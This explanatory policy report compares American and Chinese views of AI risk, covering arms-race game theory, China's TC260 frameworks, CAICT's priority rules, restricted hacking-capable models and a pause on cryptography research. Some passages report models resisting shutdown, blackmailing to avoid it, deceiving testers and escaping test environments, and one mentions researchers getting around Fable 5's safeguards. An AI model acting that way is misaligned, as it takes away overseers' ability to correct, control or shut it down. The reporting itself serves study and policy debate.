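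| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 1 |
| A cuts safeguards | A: 1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by cutting its own, getting 1 instead of 0. If B cuts them, A still does better by cutting, getting −4 instead of −5. B has the same incentives. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore cut their safeguards and get −4, although both could have had 0 by keeping them.

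Let *g* be the advantage a state gets from moving faster than its rival, and *d* the damage that one state's cuts to safeguards do to each of the two states. Whatever its rival does, a state gains *g* − *d* by cutting its safeguards, so it has a reason to cut them whenever *g* is greater than *d*. This is roughly what the secretary claimed in ranking slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But if both states act on this reasoning, the advantages cancel out and each loses 2*d*, so both can end up worse off even if the claim is true for each state separately.

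Even if each state suffered only from its own accidents, each would still have a reason to cut its safeguards, and both would end up with −2 instead of 0. This is true only if *g* is greater than *d*. If the damage were 4 points instead of 2, a state that cut its safeguards while the other kept them would get −1, and both would do better to keep them. Good evidence about accidents could therefore persuade a purely selfish state to slow down. The Pentagon's new measures will provide much more evidence about speed than about accidents.

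Defenders of the strategy can reply that a rival may cut its safeguards anyway. If B does so, A gets −5 by keeping its own and −4 by cutting them, so A does worse by holding back alone. The reply has some basis, since Chinese officials also describe falling behind as a danger. But both states would still gain from an agreement to keep their safeguards, provided that each could check whether the other was complying.

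Checking whether states kept to shared limits would be difficult, because changes to software are easier to hide than missiles. The American and Chinese leaders have agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, so they can at least state a shared limit in one narrow area. A stable international framework for AI was one of the three objectives of Biden's 2024 memorandum. The January strategy discusses cooperation with allies but proposes no limits that rivals might also accept.

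The table also exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed by giving only two choices. Some safeguards make a military stronger. Testing whether a drone mistakes friendly troops for the enemy takes time, but a force that skips the test may lose more soldiers than it would by waiting. A defence department that accepts the reply can still keep the safeguards that improve performance and those that take little time.

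The racing objection applies much less to civilian waivers than to military programmes. If an American hospital uses a diagnostic tool sooner, patients in China are no worse off, and Chinese hospitals have no new reason to skip their own tests. In the table, *g* is then a benefit to patients that nobody else loses. A government can therefore count missed medical benefits as a risk without starting a race. Military advantage, however, is relative, so a faster American programme increases the harm other countries expect from being slow.

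### What national security officials think about losing control

Some people inside the national security establishment take the danger from AI itself seriously. In a survey published on September 2, 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department.

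This appears to be the survey of national security practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit group, carried out with the Future of Life Institute. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) calls it the first of its kind and describes a meeting where experts discussed the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, so it has an interest in showing that officials are worried. "Dozens" also doesn't show how common this view is among officials, because no share is given, and worried people may have been more willing to respond.

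Officials who hold this view could still agree with the secretary's ranking. They might put the chance of losing control at 10% but believe it would be about the same however fast the Pentagon moved. Whether the ranking is right depends on how much American speed changes that probability. Suppose that losing control would do 50 points of damage to each state on the table's scale. If cutting American safeguards raised the probability from 10% to 14%, the added expected damage would be 4% of 50, or 2 points, which is less than the 3 points gained from moving faster. If it raised the probability to 18%, the added damage would be 4 points, and cutting the safeguards would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about its own security.

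## China: falling behind as a security risk

Chinese policy treats technological weakness as a threat to national security, but China's official classification of AI risks has no category for developing or using AI too slowly. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes the classification under the direction of the lead AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and has published a new version every September since 2024. The document is guidance, not law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng points out in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against it.

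### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. On the bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. So an official who worries about AI *anquan* may be thinking of a chatbot that invents facts, a thief who copies a model, or a threat to the state.

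Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is hard to express in Chinese because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gives the old name in Chinese but the new one only in English. Translating both would probably have produced the same name twice.

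The ambiguity also affects a recurring slogan in Chinese AI policy, which TC260 translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". If *anquan* here means safe products, the slogan describes a trade-off, because more testing can slow development. If it means a secure country, development is partly a way to achieve security, because a state with weak technology depends on other countries.

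### From two categories to three

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. Inherent risks, such as an algorithm whose decisions nobody can explain, come from weaknesses in models, data and the systems that AI runs on. Application risks affect cyberspace, the physical world, people's beliefs or ethics, and include phishing, propaganda and help with making weapons.

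TC260 sorted risks by where the weakness lies, so its two categories, inherent and application, don't correspond to malfunction and misuse. The inherent category includes deliberate attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. The application category also covers self-driving cars and diagnostic systems that make wrong decisions by themselves, so China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes it too narrowly as misuse or abuse.

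| Version | Main change | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent and application risks | Last of the ethical risks, as a future possibility |
| 2.0 (2025) | Adds derivative risks, such as effects on jobs, and principles for grading | The subject of a new governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Adds separate entries for AI agents and robots | Appears in all three categories |

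Derivative risks are wider effects on society. Version 1.0 said little about work except that AI would change industries and people's views on employment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, version 2.0 warned that labour would lose value and that demand for traditional workers would fall significantly. It also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Carnegie found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 proposed only to better assess how flaws spread from such models.

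*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports that the 2025 version also introduced the grading principles. In version 3.0, a risk's grade depends on factors such as how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. A model that schedules operations across a hospital network would presumably get a higher grade than the same model in a video game.

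The treatment of loss of control changed most. The 2024 version listed it after discrimination and changing attitudes to having children. In 2025 TC260 made preventing it a principle of the whole framework, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called a "major leap", according to China Daily. Version 3.0 classifies models that refuse instructions or deceive testers as an inherent risk, agents that start cyberattacks on their own as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk. It no longer treats loss of control as only a future possibility, and cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

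### Is falling behind on the official list?

Version 1.0 lists no risk of developing or adopting AI too slowly, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one where it defines its three categories. In the closest entry in both versions, TC260 accuses certain countries of using export restrictions to obstruct development elsewhere and cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may well fall behind, but the source of this risk is a hostile act by a foreign government. The entry wouldn't cover the loss if Beijing itself delayed a useful AI project. China has since introduced its own AI export controls, which Concordia AI analysed in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, in October 2026.

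Version 3.0 comes closer to treating inaction as a risk. One entry covers cyber defences that lag behind AI-assisted attacks, and adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security in cyberspace. Failing to adopt AI counts as a risk here because it leaves a weakness that attackers can exploit. The hypothetical power grid that lacks a flaw-finding tool would fit this entry, but a hospital that lacks a diagnostic tool wouldn't, because no attacker is involved.

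Version 1.0 also warns of a growing "intelligence divide" between regions. Like the similar entry in MIT's repository, this warning is about inequality, not about everyone missing out on AI's benefits.

The case for development appears in the framework's principles instead. Version 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing risks the starting point and goal of governance. It doesn't explain which takes precedence when they conflict. One practical result is the regulatory sandbox. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says sandboxes give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them.

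Chinese scholars go beyond calling development a priority and more directly call slow development a security risk. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses an article in which two academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. Huang and Yao fear a world of AI "haves and have-nots" in which China would struggle to overtake the leaders. They discuss this danger together with crime, unemployment and leaks of government data, much as the Malaysian researchers list being left behind alongside malicious use.

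Creemers summarizes the strategic reasoning as a belief that China must catch up in advanced technology to safeguard its autonomy and national security, or face Western hegemony again. This is a foreign scholar's summary, and Huang and Yao don't speak for the government. But the reasoning is easy to follow, because a country that relies on a rival's models and chips can lose access to them in a crisis, and the restrictions on chip exports to China show that this can happen.

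TC260 grades the risks on its list and pairs them with countermeasures. Because falling behind appears as a principle instead of a listed risk, Chinese officials can invoke it without estimating its likelihood or severity, or saying how much a given delay would weaken the country. Leaving it off the list doesn't make it less influential. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a separate policy, "AI Plus", to spread AI throughout society.

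Like British ministers, CAICT connects adoption with safety. In its January 2026 report, it calls unresolved problems such as bias and invented answers a serious obstacle to benefiting from AI. In its own tests, language models gave invented answers more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30% of the time. A bank that avoids such a model because it invents answers isn't underusing AI in the AI4People sense.

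### How CAICT ranked loss of control

In an earlier report, from November 2025, CAICT proposed a rule for deciding which AI risks governments should address first. It considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China describes the results:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
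| Serious risks already present in current systems | High | High | High | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Loss of control over artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Varies | Varies | Low | Low |

Loss of control thus ranks below data leaks from chatbots, even though CAICT considers it far more severe. Many risk assessments multiply severity by probability, which would give a different order. Suppose, for illustration, that data leaks have a 90% chance of happening within a year and would do 1 unit of damage, while loss of control has a 0.5% chance and would do 1,000 units. The expected damage is 0.9 units from leaks and 5 from loss of control, so loss of control would rank first.

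Maturity can reverse this order. If the technology behind data leaks scores 0.9 for maturity and the technology behind loss of control scores 0.1, multiplying by these scores gives 0.81 for leaks and 0.5 for loss of control. CAICT doesn't appear to use a formula like this, but the example shows that a third variable can outweigh a very large difference in severity. The ranking is also unstable, since raising the maturity score for loss of control from 0.1 to 0.2 would bring its result to 1.0 and put it first again.

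There is a reasonable argument for considering maturity. Money spent on defences against a dangerous future system may be wasted if nobody knows how that system will work, while a company can repair a leaking chatbot now. CAICT also wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so "medium-low" doesn't mean governments should ignore the risk.

But the technology's immaturity is one of the main reasons loss of control seems unlikely in the near term. A rule that lowers the risk's rating for both low likelihood and low maturity counts the same fact twice. It also leaves out the time needed for prevention. If researchers need ten years to find reliable controls and the technology matures in five, waiting until it matures means starting too late.

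The rule favours risks that researchers can already measure. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two models as high risk and nine as medium. CAICT gave no specific examples for the top category, but cyberattacks with such models would be a natural candidate. By contrast, CAICT acknowledged in its January report that the probability of AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, so officials can't apply the rule to that risk with much confidence.

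The January report also cites tests relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and in other tests Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time to avoid shutdown. Researchers designed these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use. But the results suggest that part of the problem exists in current systems, which would raise its priority under CAICT's rule.

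CAICT didn't rank falling behind, but its rule implies different priorities for different cases. If a proven diagnostic tool goes unused, the technology is mature and the loss is nearly certain, so the missed benefit should rank at least as high as data leaks. Artificial general intelligence is still immature, so an official who gives losing control of it a lower priority for that reason should do the same for losing the race to build it.

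### Stronger warnings in November 2026

China has discussed a general AI law for years. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and lawmakers instead added AI provisions to existing laws. AI Safety in China reported that one such revision restated the commitment to both development and safety but created no new obligations for developers.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in 2025 for faster progress on a comprehensive AI law. Zhou rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, and argued that a country without its own law would have less influence over global rules. On this view, China can also fall behind by failing to regulate. Once the law was in place, Zhou wanted further measures, including a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development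 or use of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The promise leaves open whether the government will get the power that Zhou proposed.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

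TC260 had made a similar point two months earlier, writing in version 3.0 that AI was beginning to accelerate its own improvement and questioning whether its speed and direction might exceed human control. But TC260 is a technical committee, while the party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials across the country what to take seriously. If officials accept that models already show such signs, CAICT's rule would no longer justify a medium-low priority, because the risk would be both severe and present in current systems.

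The warnings haven't led Beijing to support slower development. In September 2026, when American AI leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei renewed calls to slow down, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump also rejected restraint, on the grounds that it would only benefit China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he called for AI to remain under human control, but neither government agreed to slow development.

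Xi called for cooperation on safety again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). As in the racing problem, Beijing may see no contradiction between believing that uncontrolled AI is dangerous and expecting that stopping would leave it at a rival's mercy. In May, an expert interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it. The November statements suggest that they have moved closer to taking it seriously. The change may be affecting companies too. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) observes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

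### Do definitions of risk serve the people who write them?

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) suggests why governments that agree on the dangers of AI still compete. The essay, published in China Daily and on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, argues that defining AI risk has itself become a form of international competition. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, and climate scientists can track agreed indicators. But no one can yet prove whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, so states and companies can promote the definition that suits them.

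In Dong's account, this reverses the usual order of policymaking. People first choose a story about risk and a way of governing it, then look for technical threats that fit. American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's focus on ethics draws on its experience in regulating data. China presents AI safety as a global public good that a few countries shouldn't monopolise, which challenges Western dominance. Companies do the same when they choose safety tests that their own products do well on.

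One can extend the argument to the other governments and bodies that classify AI risks:

| Government or body | What it emphasises | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute | Being left behind | Firms and exporters that need help to keep up with foreign rivals |
| United Nations advisory body | Missed uses | Poorer countries that want money, training and computing power |
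| European Union | Harm to health, safety and rights | Regulators with experience in enforcing such rules |
| United Kingdom | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | A government whose testing institute gives it influence over AI companies |
| United States, defence department | Moving too slowly | Commanders who want new systems and the companies that sell them |
| China | Foreign supply cut-offs, alongside technical flaws and misuse | Companies that need foreign chips and a state that wants to replace them |

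The pattern is plausible but weak as evidence, because it's easy to find a matching interest once one knows the definition. If Britain had emphasised job losses, one could have pointed to its trade unions. A better test is to look for governments that name risks inconvenient to them.

China's warnings about open-source models are such a case, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-source models. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for rules that outsiders can't audit, a complaint that applies to the best-known American products. Version 2.0's remedy for open-source misuse was vague. This suggests that a government's interests may influence what it does about a risk more than whether it admits the risk exists.

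Interests within a country also conflict. The European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties partly because its companies wanted more time, although by Dong's reasoning strict rules give Europe an advantage. The US defence department considers slowness the greater danger, so Dong's description of a country preoccupied with existential risk no longer fits the department. A change of government altered the emphasis, but the wish to stay ahead of China remained.

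A definition that clearly serves someone's interest may still be correct. Chinese chip buyers gain if everyone regards export controls as a risk, and export controls really can leave them without chips. Outsiders can use Dong's argument to decide which claims to check most carefully, but they still need evidence to decide whether a claim is true. The same applies to expert panels, since Dong thinks computer scientists, philosophers and economists also emphasise the dangers that make their work look important.

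Dong leaves room for cooperation. Governments need sound research, contingency plans and practical safeguards however they define the risks. Negotiators can also bargain more effectively if they understand the interests behind a rival's definition. Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from the results.

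This would work well for many uses of AI. If one country licenses diagnostic tools quickly and another requires longer trials, they can compare how their patients fare. It would work less well for loss of control, because a failed experiment in one country could harm all the others. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese regulator organises, has therefore proposed more central coordination through the United Nations. According to AI Safety in China, the plan includes shared early warnings and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments.

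The agreement that Xi and Trump reached in September 2026 is closer to Dong's approach. Their governments will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They can do this without agreeing on whether falling behind is a security risk, but they will have to agree on which events are serious enough to report.

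## Restricted AI models for hacking and code-breaking: the cost to defenders

An AI model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a criminal who wants to break in and to the engineer trying to keep the criminal out. A company that withholds the model keeps it from both of them. Withholding it therefore gives up some security, so even an official who cares only about security has to count inaction as a risk, as in the example of the hypothetical power grid. In 2026, AI companies and the American government faced this choice with real systems, and the companies tried several ways of giving defenders a head start.

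### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

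Anthropic considered the risks of both misuse and inaction. It feared that criminals would exploit a public release. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, so if defenders did nothing in the meantime, attackers would find security flaws first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the restricted release "differential access" and describes it as limited to a few major technology companies.

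Many defenders had no access at first. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group included few organisations from power, water or health care. On June 2 it invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to fill some of these gaps. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

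That comparison exaggerates the loss, because most organisations run software that somebody else wrote. A hospital without access to Mythos is still safer if Microsoft uses the model to fix flaws in Windows and the hospital installs the update. But the hospital gains nothing for software it wrote itself or bought from a small supplier outside the programme.

### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

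In about six weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

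Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects. These were the results by May 22:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some of these flaws were reported unchecked at the maintainers' request. The count was early, since maintainers by convention have 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. But there were too few people to do the work. Many maintainers are volunteers, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

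This changes the estimate of what the excluded defenders lost. Giving a second organisation access to Mythos would mostly have lengthened the queue of flaws awaiting repair in open-source projects whose maintainers are already overwhelmed. Companies that employ their own programmers were better able to make repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that it sold generally, customers used the tool to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own code. That figure covers flaws of every severity, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75, but it suggests that the ability to make repairs mattered at least as much as access to the best model.

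### Was the model far ahead?

Anthropic profits if customers believe its models are exceptionally capable, so the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI distinguished between two abilities that an attacker needs, discovering a flaw and developing an exploit, which means working out how to take advantage of a known flaw.

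Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some sceptics had found the two models equally good, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up, though earlier models had already been improving rapidly.

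The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had also started spending much more on searching for them, partly using credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than its predecessors. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

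If Epoch AI is right, there was a reasonable case for restricting the model. Its clearest advance was in developing exploits, which attackers need most, although defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Defenders without access could still find many flaws with commercially available models. They mainly lost time, because they had less help sorting real dangers from false alarms.

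The head start was also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The AI Security Institute put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking skills, which suggests a similar period. Such a restriction therefore gives defenders perhaps six months to a year, and its value depends on how much they fix in that time.

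### The public version and the export controls

Anthropic released a model of the same class on June 9, in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for everyone and Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

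Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. Someone who tests a hospital's network for a living might trigger them all day. The June release therefore gave the public the model's benefits for programming and office work, but most defenders outside Glasswing still lacked its most advanced security skills.

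Such filters can affect many honest users when attackers send few of the requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and that a filter diverts 99% of those and 20% of the rest. It diverts 99 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The filter is worthwhile only if stopping a malicious request prevents more than about 200 times the harm that diverting a legitimate one causes. This is plausible, because an attack on a power company can hurt many people, while a diverted engineer still gets an answer from a weaker model. But if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, stopping the request prevents almost no harm.

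The American government and Anthropic soon disagreed about such a case. On June 12, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from accessing either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

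Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what caused the recall. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work, which other models could already do. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and ran these tests itself, but if the results are correct, the recall removed very little danger.

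Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could presumably have gone back to it. The recall may therefore have harmed ordinary customers more than the defence of critical software.

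When Fable 5 came back, it had a new classifier that made it less useful to defenders. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block the Amazon technique, which it did more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is how programmers find and repair flaws. To make future decisions more consistent, Anthropic proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria. The first is how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. This is the marginal risk that the International AI Safety Report recommends using to judge open-weight models.

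Differential access has since become more common. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation-only arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. A small hospital's security team can now apply, though it still has to qualify.

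### What defenders lose when a model knows less

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The reduction doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot still gave up only about a sixth of the possible improvement over the predecessor, or 9.5 of 57.5 percentage points. If the extra failures were mostly on the hardest tasks, expert attackers and defenders would notice the difference more than beginners would.

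Defenders lose some ability to test their own systems, because a security team staging a mock attack needs much of the same knowledge as a criminal. They may also find it harder to tell whether a reported flaw is dangerous. The score doesn't capture the size of these losses, because it measures attacking skill and not how well the model repairs code or detects intruders. Moonshot could help determine their size by publishing results for defensive tasks before and after the removal.

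Anthropic's method can treat defenders and attackers differently. Anthropic runs its models on computers that it or its business partners control, so it can give a verified defender the version with fewer safeguards. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so anyone could have avoided a filter on Moonshot's servers by running the model elsewhere. Removing hacking and code-breaking material affects hospitals and criminals equally, but it lasts longer than a filter because a user who wants the knowledge back has to train the model further. Well-funded attackers and defenders can do that, but small security teams and unskilled criminals probably can't.

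The model seems to have stayed competitive after the removal. By December 3 it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Defenders who can't get into an access programme, or can't send confidential code to an American company, therefore have a strong model they can run themselves. Its hacking score is still far above the previous version's 33%, so attackers have also gained a great deal.

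### Five days in October: the PHP flaws

Two days before Moonshot's release, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, published emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

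Defenders therefore had at most five days between the fixes and the first successful attacks. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the details, to give users time to update. A website that took the full 45 days to update would have been exposed to these attacks for most of that time.

The flaws existed before the audits. Without the audits, attackers could have used similar models to find the same flaws while no fix existed and no one knew to restrict access. The benefit of the audits depends on how soon that would have happened, which nobody knows. If attackers would have needed ten more years, the audits brought the danger forward, but if they would have needed only ten more weeks, the audits probably prevented something much worse than a few days of limited access to the BBC.

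Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned of such a race and said organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes an earlier statement in which intelligence agencies asked executives to use AI "deliberately to strengthen defense". Both groups were describing a risk of inaction, though the companies also sell the tools they recommend.

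### The request to pause code-breaking research

A programmer can usually correct a software flaw, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to deal with because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two encryption methods. One was a proposed standard and the other a simplified version of a widely used cipher, so no system in use was in danger.

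VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later took more serious findings privately to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and breaks those of other countries. The companies told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken encryption in use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

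On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, and referred to recent discoveries by AI companies. The next day, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

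Anthropic and OpenAI neither mentioned the request nor announced a pause in a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also cited an article by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography.

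Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making them. Her company sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

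The participants were worried about different sources of risk:

| Claim | Who makes it | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|
| China could steal the findings and use them | Some intelligence officials, according to VandeHei | Misuse |
| AI models could help users develop new attacks | Anthropic and OpenAI | Misuse |
| Slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries | Goldwasser, Anthropic and OpenAI | Inaction |
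| Delay in replacing old encryption exposes sensitive information | NSA | Slow upgrades, whether or not anyone uses AI |

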